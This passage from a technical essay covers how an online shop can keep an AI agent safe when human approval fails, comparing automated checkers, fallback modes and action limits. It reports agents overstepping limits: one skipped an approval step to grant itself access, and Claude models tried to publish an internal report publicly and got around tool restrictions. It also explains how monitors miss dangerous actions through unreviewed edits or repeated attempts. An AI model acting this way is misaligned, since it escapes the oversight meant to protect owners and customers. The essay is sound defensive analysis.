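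People also need to be able to declare a fallback when the monitors detect no problem. One of Bashi AI's scripts read a summary status instead of the required test result and recorded four merges as having passed. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that began before the merge. Declaring a fallback should require the same proof of identity as giving an approval. Otherwise, an intruder who can't forge an approval could start a fallback with a phone call.

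## Choosing between stopping, waiting and continuing

When the gateway marks approval as failed, the shop's agent might keep all, some or none of its authority. The table starts with the option that leaves the agent the least authority.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | Everything the agent could still damage | Its unfinished work | The agent is halfway through a change that is dangerous to abandon |
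| Freeze everything | The same, while keeping the agent's memory and pending requests | All of the night's work, including the harmless part | A fault is already costing money and the agent could safely fix it |
| Refuse only the unapproved action | Whatever that action could have damaged | Any work that depends on it | An attacker may control the agent |
| Bring the current task to a stable point | Data and services that would otherwise stay half-changed | A few more minutes of unreviewed work | The task itself may be the attacker's |
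| Continue inside an action envelope | Customers and revenue | Any harm the limits allow | The limits assume conditions that no longer hold |

### From ending the run to carrying on

Ending the run is the best response when the agent itself may be the problem, because a stopped agent can't look for another way to act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that does this in the company's own model tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping a test causes little disruption because no customer is waiting for it to finish.

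Stopping an agent in the middle of a change can leave the change half finished. If an operator sends Claude Code the usual signal to stop a program, it kills any command still running and starts no new ones, according to Anthropic's documentation. It records that it killed the command, but this doesn't undo a half-finished file move. If somebody later resumes the session, Claude Code continues the unfinished turn, so an operator who stopped a run because it looked suspicious should start a new session instead.

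A freeze blocks every action at the gateway, including routine ones, but keeps the agent's memory and pending requests. This suits a suspected forgery because investigators can examine the agent as it was, and the agent can resume if the alarm was false.

Refusing only the unapproved action is a sensible default when the engineer's phone is dead and nobody doubts the agent. If the agent can't get permission to delete old logs, it can still read logs, diagnose the next fault and prepare a repair for the engineer to approve later.

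A task like the move of customer records mentioned earlier is safer to interrupt if the agent works in batches. Suppose the agent is copying 500,000 records to a new database, 10,000 at a time, and approval fails during batch 23. The shop uses the old database until the copy is complete, so the end of any batch is a stable point, and the agent can finish batch 23 and stop. Switching the shop to the new database is a separate action that needs its own approval. Without stable points, the agent would have to finish all 50 batches or undo 22 of them, so whoever designs the task needs to create these points in advance.

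An agent can also misjudge where a stable point is. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which a Claude model was told to stop before the final submission of a web form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The shop's gateway should therefore count the batches itself and refuse batch 24.

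Continuing inside an action envelope leaves the agent with the most authority. The shop can combine it with the other choices during a single outage. While the engineer is out of reach, the agent might finish its batch and restart a listed web server, but still be refused permission to delete the logs.

### What current tools do when nobody can approve

Developers can run Claude Code from a script with nobody watching. If the agent attempts an action that needs approval and nothing is available to approve it, Claude Code refuses the action. An option for unattended runs also tells the model that nobody can approve the request and that it shouldn't retry. The run then continues with other work, and its final report can list the refusals. The option also stops Claude Code from waiting on an outside approval program, which may itself have failed.

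A stricter setting, dontAsk mode, blocks any action that would normally prompt a person for approval. Anthropic says the agent can still read files in its working folders, run read-only commands and do anything its owner has allowed in advance. The mode also blocks actions the owner has marked "always ask", because there is nobody to ask.

Repeated refusals have different effects depending on whether a user is present. In an interactive session where an automated check reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In an unattended run with no approval program, the blocked actions don't run, but the agent keeps working and can try other things. This seems backwards, since an unattended run has more need of a stopping point. The shop could have its gateway count refusals and freeze the agent after a set number.

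For some very destructive deletions, such as removing a user's whole home folder, Claude Code can show a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the command. After three of these prompts expire, it immediately refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. This approach fails closed after a short wait, so an absent user doesn't hold up the rest of the work.

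OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes a similar approach. As of May 2026, *Non-interactive mode* says that unattended runs can only read files by default, and advises developers to grant the fewest extra permissions a job needs. Codex also ends the run with an error if an outside tool server that the developer has marked as required fails to start. Stopping is sensible when the job can't safely run without that server.

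Workflow systems are designed to wait, and Cloudflare's can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. When a pending call is approved, one version reruns the agent's code from the start but takes the results of completed calls from a log, so a payment made before the pause doesn't go out twice. Claude Code can also hold a single tool call with no deadline for an answer, but by default it deletes the saved session after 30 days.

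A deadline is only useful if the program handles it correctly. Cloudflare's guide includes an expense workflow that waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the expense without checking that approval arrived. A later example in the guide does check, and stops with an error if the deadline has passed. If a timeout returns an empty answer, as the later example assumes, a system copied from the first example would fail open, paying expenses that nobody had approved.

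Claude Code can also continue when a safety check fails. A company can add a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before an action, for example to enforce a company policy. If the hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped file name, Claude Code usually continues without that check, though its other permission rules still apply. Developers can now set a hook to block the action if the hook fails, and any hook that enforces a safety rule should have that setting.

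### Comparing the costs of a full disk

At 2:00, one of the shop's disks is nearly full and the engineer isn't answering. Once the disk fills, the shop will lose $2,000 an hour. The agent expects the outage to last three hours, so it expects waiting to cost $6,000.

The agent could attach extra storage for $50 and remove it later. It could also delete old logs for free, but this has a 2% chance of destroying records worth $500,000.

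| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 × $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Add storage | Fixed price | $50 |
| Delete old logs | 2% × $500,000 | $10,000 |

Adding storage saves an expected $5,950 compared with waiting. Deleting logs costs $4,000 more than waiting, so it would be wrong even if the shop had no storage to add.

Buying storage is still worthwhile even if the estimates are far off. At $2,000 an hour, the $50 of storage pays for itself if it prevents 90 seconds of downtime. If the agent isn't sure the disk will fill, storage is still worth buying when the chance that it will is above 0.83% ($50 divided by $6,000).

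Extra storage also gives the engineer time to return and check what the logs contain before they are deleted. Once the disk has room, delaying the deletion for a few hours does almost no harm, while deleting the logs could destroy something that nobody can replace.

AWS recommends classifying actions by impact and reversibility, which gives the same result without the arithmetic. Under its scheme, agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone and get approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. In a "notify" tier between these, actions go ahead and an operator is kept informed. During an outage, the notifications may depend on the same failed channel, so the shop should decide in advance which of those actions may go ahead when nobody can see the notice.

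### When the numbers can't be trusted

The comparison for log deletion is much more sensitive to the estimated risk. Deletion and waiting have the same expected cost when the chance of destroying the records is 1.2%, because 1.2% of $500,000 is $6,000. If the true chance is 1%, deletion has an expected cost of $5,000 and looks better than waiting.

The shop probably doesn't know the chance that precisely. Suppose the 2% comes from 50 past deletions, one of which destroyed something important. A standard 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from about $250 to $53,000. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1.2%, the shop would need about 250 deletions without a loss.

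The choice also depends on how long the outage would last. At a 2% risk, deleting the logs and waiting have the same expected cost if the outage would last five hours. An agent that assumed nobody would arrive until 8:00 would expect waiting to cost $12,000 and could justify deleting the logs, even if it had learned nothing new about what they contain.

Uncertainty about the probability doesn't rule out deletion by itself, because the expected cost of a single decision depends only on the best estimate of that probability, however uncertain it is. But uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a comparison that a small adjustment would reverse. Expected cost also treats a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a certain loss of $10,000, although a small shop could survive losing $10,000 and might be ruined by losing $500,000.

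An attacker makes these estimates still less reliable. The 2% figure applies to nights when nobody is trying to make a deletion go wrong. An attacker could fake a disk alarm, move valuable records into the folder of old logs and block the engineer's answers. The chance that a deletion destroys the records would then be close to 100%. The attacker may also want the logs themselves deleted because they contain evidence of the break-in.

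Even rare attacks can change whether deletion is better than waiting. Suppose the ordinary risk is 1%, which makes deletion slightly better, and an attacker has staged a share *q* of these incidents to destroy the records. The total risk is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 1%. If one incident in 100 is staged, the risk is 1.99% and the expected loss rises from $5,000 to $9,950. Deletion stops being worthwhile when about one incident in 500 is staged. The shop has no good way to measure *q*, but it is probably higher when approvals are missing, because blocking them could be part of the attack.

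An attacker can exploit the storage rule too, but with much less effect. By filling the disk every five minutes from 2:00 to 7:00, the attacker could make the agent buy storage 60 times, at a cost of $3,000. If the gateway allows only three purchases a night, the shop can lose at most $150 a night on storage. When an attacker may be choosing the circumstances, the worst possible loss is a better guide than the average one. By that measure, buying storage is clearly better than deleting logs, because its worst possible loss is almost half a million dollars lower.

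### Why people should choose beforehand

An agent could in principle do these calculations itself at 2:00. But agents sometimes look for ways around obstacles, and their judgement is least reliable when they have an unfinished task and no permission to complete it.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of a company assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that a deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request within seconds and went directly to the system that grants permissions. Nobody had told it to do that, and there was no attack. The agent had effectively treated the approver's absence as a reason to proceed without approval.

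A technical fault can have the same effect. In August 2026 Anthropic described a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Publishing it there was a bad choice, even though it would have got the file uploaded, because the report was internal and the failed upload hadn't changed that.

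Anthropic found more behaviour of this kind when it reviewed its models' use of real websites. In its report of 9 October 2026, it attributed most cases to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Models submitted forms they shouldn't have, and got around limits on their tools and on access to some public data. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

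These examples don't show how often agents improvise. Vuppala describes a single test, and Anthropic went looking for problems, so its cases aren't a representative sample. Anthropic says that when its automated check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. But even rare improvisation matters when an agent makes thousands of tool calls and nobody is available to stop the bad ones.

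Anthropic's assessment of earlier, more serious security incidents gives another reason not to leave the calculation to the agent. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. An agent with those tendencies could estimate the risk of deleting logs at 0.5% because that figure lets it finish the job, and would then reach the wrong answer despite correct arithmetic.

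Training may reduce the problem. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions, though the company said that alignment training alone might not be enough. Anthropic also said its new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in its tests. That is a weak test, since the tools may do worse on new workarounds.

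Vuppala's remedy is an enforcement point like the shop's gateway. The assistant can check who has access, but only a separate service can change it, and only after an approval. When the application refuses a direct attempt, the assistant tells the user that the request is still waiting and offers a backup approver if company policy names one.

Nobody can foresee every fault, so some night a rule fixed beforehand will stop the agent from making a cheap repair that any engineer would have approved, and the shop will lose $6,000. The shop can reduce such losses by adding the repair to its rules the next day. If the agent could make exceptions instead, anyone who can mislead it could obtain them too.

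The people writing the rules have time to find out what the old logs contain, ask what records the law requires the shop to keep, and argue about whether 2% is realistic. They can then give the gateway a short rule that allows three storage purchases a night and no deletions. At 2:00 the agent can't exceed that rule, but it can always do less, for example by waiting when it isn't sure the disk alarm is genuine.

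## Handing decisions to a substitute reviewer

The shop's fixed rule lets the agent buy storage at 2:00, but the old logs have to wait until somebody can decide whether to delete them. A substitute reviewer is a second person or an automated checker that decides when the usual reviewer, here the on-call engineer, can't. With one, the shop can keep approving actions one at a time through at least part of an outage.

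### A deputy, a second team or a program

| Substitute | Independence from the engineer | Capacity | What could disable both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | A different person, but probably with the same training and habits | About 40 more requests an hour | A fault in the approval service they share |
| Second team in another time zone | Different people on a different network, awake during the shop's night | About 40 an hour for each reviewer | A fault in the shop's gateway, or an incident that keeps both teams busy |
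| Automated checker | Doesn't get tired, but may run on the same model as the agent | More than 1,000 an hour | A fault in the gateway or the shop's internet connection |

A deputy who is reached through the same channel as the original reviewer can't help when that channel fails. If the approval service is down 4% of the time and each engineer is out of reach for personal reasons 1% of the time, one engineer is unavailable about 5% of the time. Adding a deputy on the same service only reduces this to just over 4%. If the deputy has a separate service that fails just as often but independently, both are unavailable only about 0.25% of the time. A second phone on the same mobile network isn't fully separate, and neither is a second approval page behind the same login system.

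Adding people may also not be enough in a surge. When a fault raises requests to 120 an hour, the engineer and a deputy together answer 80, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. A third reviewer would bring the total to 120, which only keeps up with new requests and leaves no time to clear a backlog. An automated checker has far more capacity. In tests reported in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one took a median of about three seconds per command.

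A second team may have time to review requests but not know which of the shop's logs matter. It also needs the authority to approve actions and its own signing keys. The shop has to arrange both beforehand because its rule delays new keys by a day.

If the engineer's phone may have been stolen, a deputy with a separate device can still give trustworthy answers. An automated checker doesn't depend on the phone either, but an attacker who controls the agent can choose the commands the checker evaluates, and perhaps some of the surrounding text.

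### What the checker receives and what it may approve

Claude Code's automated checker is called auto mode. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in a terminal now start in this mode on every plan. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, so a company has to turn on auto mode for an overnight agent.

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then allows read-only actions and most file edits inside the working folder. Most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to a second model called the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

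The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except for simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why. An agent could argue that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and reading that argument might lead the classifier to allow the deletion. Planted instructions usually enter through tool results, so withholding the results keeps those instructions from reaching the classifier directly. Anthropic's documentation describes these inputs only for checks that Claude Code sends itself, and Anthropic's servers now run the check in many sessions.

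The classifier isn't given the agent's messages or the tool results, so if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

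A user can authorise a dangerous action by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a project's shared code history, because it doesn't name the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. Users can also prohibit actions. If an engineer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the engineer lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long session, so a deny rule is safer for an engineer who will be asleep.

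Codex runs its agent inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and the network connections it can make. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that requests to exceed those limits can go to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer receives user messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. Codex withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, so it can find out where a job name came from. However, a planted instruction is more likely to reach it than a reviewer that sees less.

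OpenAI (2026) describes its own use of auto-review, in which the reviewer may approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on doesn't open more folders or enable network access, and the reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise go to a person. Some of those requests, such as those for permission to operate a desktop app, still go to a person.

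Auto mode changes more than who reviews each action. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks a person before most file edits, but in auto mode it makes most edits in the working folder without review. Auto mode also suspends the broadest permission rules users wrote, which makes it stricter than Manual mode in that respect. A company that changes modes therefore needs to check which actions will have no reviewer, as well as who reviews the rest.

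The shop can avoid widening the agent's permissions by not changing its gateway's list of consequential actions. The gateway would send the checker the same requests it sends the engineer, but accept the checker's approval for only some of them, such as restarts. Deletions would still need a person's signature.

### People and the checker on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest comparison between people and its checker. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

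The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had stopped.

The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers stopped 5% of those, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The other 110 got past both, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

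Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. At 30 requests an hour, the shop's engineer would reach 50 prompts in an hour and 40 minutes.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier figure was 93%). Neither figure is good evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they do push back on some things, but people can reject a safe plan because they dislike the approach. The decline during sessions is better evidence of fatigue, since the planted command was clearly dangerous whenever it appeared.

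The setting probably made the human reviewers look worse than they would on their own systems. They had no data of their own at risk and were trying to finish a coding task. In the display experiment described earlier, volunteers whose only job was to judge requests refused between 45% and 76% of the unsafe ones, depending on what they saw. An on-call engineer would probably perform somewhere between these two groups. The planted commands also favored the checker, because a program reading the text should find "clearly dangerous" commands the easiest to catch.

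Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also chose a modest standard of being as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Still, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very large, and a fairer setting seems unlikely to close it for people who approve prompts while doing other work. The gap is much weaker evidence about a deputy who only reviews.

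Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model graded how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

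These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often harmless sessions got flagged. If each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or adjust for the type of work. The result fits the experiment with testers, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

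### Why other tests give such different answers

Estimates of the share of dangerous actions that the checkers miss range from 7% to 81%. The tests covered different versions and, more importantly, different kinds of danger. Besides the study of testers, Anthropic tested an early version on actions from its own employees' sessions, and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked a later one. OpenAI's results come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

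| Test | Version | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | Auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Auto mode; no version number given | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research | Auto mode before and after improvements; no version number given | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% before, 7% after |
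| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the checker | Artificial examples of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Auto mode in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent | 142 unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the checker would treat that as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully reviewing every action.

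The early version also shows the tradeoff in using a stricter checker. It had a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsidered whatever the first flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage raised misses to 17% and cut needless blocks to 0.4%. If those rates applied to the shop's 240 requests a night, the stricter first stage alone would refuse about 20 harmless requests, and the two stages together would refuse about one. Twenty refusals would be reasonable on a night when nobody else is checking, provided the refused work can wait until morning.

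Apollo spent two weeks inserting attacks into coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic never had access to. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic used, though Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

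Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also hired, tested whether planted instructions could make an agent do serious harm. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review.

But this is mainly a test of the agents. With all permission checks off, attacks on the Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review made a bigger difference, since attacks on the OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time without it. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, and both products used Trajectory's browser tools instead of their makers' own, which have extra safeguards. OpenAI has also released a newer version of auto-review since the test. Even the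 perfect score leaves some doubt, because the test repeated the same 72 scenarios. If those were a random sample, up to about 4% of such scenarios could still defeat the system.

OpenAI's own evaluation gives a better result for auto-review on planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of artificial attacks involving hostile code, stolen secrets and uploads. This fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered most of the extra misses minor. The reviewer approved 99.1% of ordinary requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

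The stress test by Ji and colleagues is the closest to the shop's work. They wrote 128 requests to restart services, cancel computing jobs, delete old code branches or clear stored files. Many were vague, such as a remark that a stale job "could use attention", and each environment contained similar items that the agent had no permission to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of the unsafe ones through.

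Part of the problem was that the checker never saw many of the actions. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited a file in the working folder that recorded the state of the jobs or stored files, and auto mode doesn't review such edits. Of the 160 actions the checker did see, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The 70% figure is a fairer measure of the checker's judgement, but a user would have experienced the overall miss rate of 81%. One type of task, clearing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would have been 64%.

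On the restart tasks, auto mode made the opposite error and blocked 13 of 40 safe actions. For the shop, that could mean a broken checkout that nobody is allowed to fix.

These figures don't estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. When Anthropic launched the feature, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* already warned that the checker may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or the checker lacks context. The company has since changed the checker's default model and its rules, which now require it to block changes to a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named. The current version may therefore do better on these tasks, but most edits in the working folder still go unreviewed.

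Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI agent security, responded to Anthropic's August results by asking for more independent confirmation, and suggested a malicious software package as one attack to try. Wu and colleagues later tested a similar danger, in which an innocent-looking command runs a program with hidden harmful behaviour. For example, a user might ask for "make clean", which normally deletes temporary build files, in a project where somebody has changed it to delete the source code as well, which the text of the command doesn't reveal.

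Wu and colleagues tested the design of Claude Code 2.1.288's auto mode without Anthropic's models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker. Of 102 tasks with hidden harm, 71.6% ended badly with no approval system and 62.7% with auto mode. They then replaced auto mode with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the same checker model what changed. With this system, 6.9% of the tasks ended badly. It blocked 2% of harmless versions of the tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

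This suggests that a checker may be limited most by the information it lacks, and that making it stricter won't help much. Trial runs also can't undo an email or a payment, and a malicious program could behave well until the trial is over, a possibility the researchers didn't test. The shop could test deleting the logs on a copy of the disk, but that wouldn't show whether a tax inspector will want them next year.

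### When the checker can't decide either

An automated checker can fail to return a verdict, and both Claude Code and Codex treat that as a refusal. If Anthropic's server can't finish checking an action, or its response arrives incomplete, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row with no verdict, it can stop the agent's current turn (its work since the user's last message). *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide, describes a Codex review that times out as a denial. According to OpenAI, Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that it doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

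Many companies route all their AI traffic through their own single gateway. If that gateway cuts responses short, it can cause these denials for every agent behind it. When Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code falls back to another checker, usually the session's own model. That keeps reviews going but makes them somewhat less independent, since the model that proposed a bad action may also tend to approve it.

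Separate limits apply to repeated refusals. The figures for Claude Code come from its current documentation, and those for Codex are as of May 2026.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Total refusals | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| What happens at the limit | A person has to approve actions again | Codex interrupts the turn |
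| How work resumes | The person approves an action, which turns auto mode back on | The user steps in, and can approve one retry of a refused action |

Users can't change Claude Code's limits. In Codex, even a retry the user has approved goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse it again.

The limits matter because every attempt is another chance to get past the checker. If a checker misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries three different dangerous actions has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that tries 20 has a 98% chance. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a checker that refuses one version of a deletion will probably refuse a similar one. The risk still rises with each attempt.

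Claude Code's response to repeated refusals doesn't help much during an outage, because it sends the decision back to the person who wasn't answering. Anthropic originally designed unattended runs to end at the refusal limit, which would suit the shop better than the current behavior of letting the agent continue. The gateway can count refusals itself and stop the agent after three in a row, the same limit Claude Code uses.

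The shop could then use its substitutes in a fixed order. At 2:10 the gateway calls the deputy through a separate service. If the deputy doesn't answer by 2:15, the checker may approve restarts of individual servers, but deletions and payment changes wait for a person. The gateway signs these approvals with the checker's own key and records them under the checker's name, so the engineer can tell in the morning which restarts no person reviewed.

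## Writing the limits for unapproved action

If the deputy doesn't answer and the automated checker is down too, nobody reviews the agent's actions until morning. Until then, an action envelope that the shop's owners wrote weeks earlier determines what the agent can do. The envelope must be precise enough for the gateway to apply automatically.

### What goes into an envelope

| Component | Limit for the shop's agent | What it prevents |
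|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | Restart a server, add a server, extend a disk | Every other kind of action, including deletions |
| Named targets | Restarts of web-1 to web-4; extensions of the log disks | A restart of the payment database |
| Amount per action | One server, or one $50 extension | A single call that adds 500 servers |
| Rate | Three restarts an hour | All the restarts in the first minute |
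| Total budget | 20 restarts, 10 extra servers and 3 extensions a night | Losses that build up slowly |
| Required conditions | Before a restart, the other three web servers have passed a health check in the last minute | A restart that leaves too few servers running |
| Data that may leave | Alerts to the engineers containing a server name and an error code | Customer records in a free-text message |
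| Delegation | No sub-agents | Sub-agents that each claim a full allowance |
| Start condition | The gateway has declared the approval channel disrupted | An agent that decides for itself when it needs no approval |
| End time | 7:00, or earlier if an engineer takes over | Authority that outlasts the outage |

The rate limit restricts how much damage the agent can do before somebody notices a problem, and the total limit covers the case where nobody notices. At three restarts an hour, the agent could make 24 during an eight-hour overnight outage, so it would reach the total limit of 20 before the night ended.

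As with approval records, the gateway should check the conditions with its own measurements, not the agent's reports.

The agent needs limits on what it may send as well as on what it can read. *Agent-Native Applications*, which uses the term "behavioral envelope", points out that an agent may need internal data to do its job but should not pass that data on. The shop's agent has to read error logs, some of which contain customers' addresses, but an alert with two fixed fields leaves little room for them.

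Sub-agents, like copies of an agent, need to share one budget. If each agent had its own budget of 20 restarts, and one agent started three sub-agents that each started three more, the 13 agents could make 260 restarts. A company that needs sub-agents should also limit their number and the levels of delegation. The sample limits in *Agent-Native Applications* allow a coordinating agent at most three sub-agents, two levels of delegation and 25 tool calls, and allow the whole application at most $1.00 and 180 seconds.

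### Why "routine" isn't a limit

The gateway can't reliably apply a rule that allows "low-risk" or "routine" actions, though such a rule would be much quicker to write, because nothing in a restart request shows whether the restart is routine. The same restart could be harmless at 2:00 and expensive during a midday sale, and two engineers might disagree about whether it is routine.

A language model would most likely make that judgement during the outage. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a model that reads the same untrusted material as the request, because an attacker's text could lead it to class a dangerous action as low risk. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the decision. A model can suggest a risk level, but the rules have to check it.

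The people writing the limits can still use the idea of "low risk". They can agree that restarting web-2 is low risk, then give the gateway a rule about web-2.

The rules also have to check the values an agent gives a tool, not just which tool it uses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. One tool in the design changes how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to four is ordinary, but setting it to zero switches the program off.

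The design's sample rules block an agent from cutting a service to zero copies but allow it to cut to one, which might be nearly as bad for a busy checkout. In production, a person would still have to approve the change. During an outage, nobody would be there to catch the mistake, so the envelope needs a minimum number of copies based on the service's actual load.

### The most an envelope can cost

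Once each permitted action has a maximum count and a maximum loss, the owners can work out the most they could lose. If the envelope permits action type *i* at most *nᵢ* times, and each such action loses at most *Lᵢ*, the worst-case loss is

*B* = *n₁L₁* + *n₂L₂* + … = Σ *nᵢLᵢ*

| Action | Maximum count | Maximum loss per action | Maximum total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 20 | $100 | $2,000 |
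| Extra server, for 12 hours at $4 an hour | 10 | $48 | $480 |
| Storage extension | 3 | $50 | $150 |
| All actions | | | $2,630 |

The loss per action has to be a maximum, not an average. The shop loses $2,000 an hour when its checkout is down, so three minutes of downtime costs $100. Most restarts cost far less because the other servers handle the traffic. But if a restarted server could stay down for an hour, $100 might be too low. The shop can keep the maximum at $100 by having a spare server take over after three minutes.

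Extra servers also keep costing money after the envelope ends. A server the agent adds at 6:55 will run until 18:55, or longer if nobody remembers to switch it off. For $48 to be the maximum cost, the gateway has to switch it off after 12 hours.

As long as the gateway enforces the limits, the $2,630 bound holds whatever the agent does, so the owners can ask whether the shop could survive that loss instead of predicting the agent's behavior. The calculation also shows which permissions matter. Halving the number of restarts would lower the bound by $1,000, but permitting one deletion of the old logs, which might destroy records worth $500,000, would raise it to $502,630.

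Some losses can't be included in the sum because nobody can put a convincing maximum on them. Leaked customer records are one example, so it is better to exclude any action that could leak them from what the agent may do without approval.

### When harmless actions combine

The sum also assumes that the loss from one action doesn't depend on the others, and this assumption is its most likely source of error.

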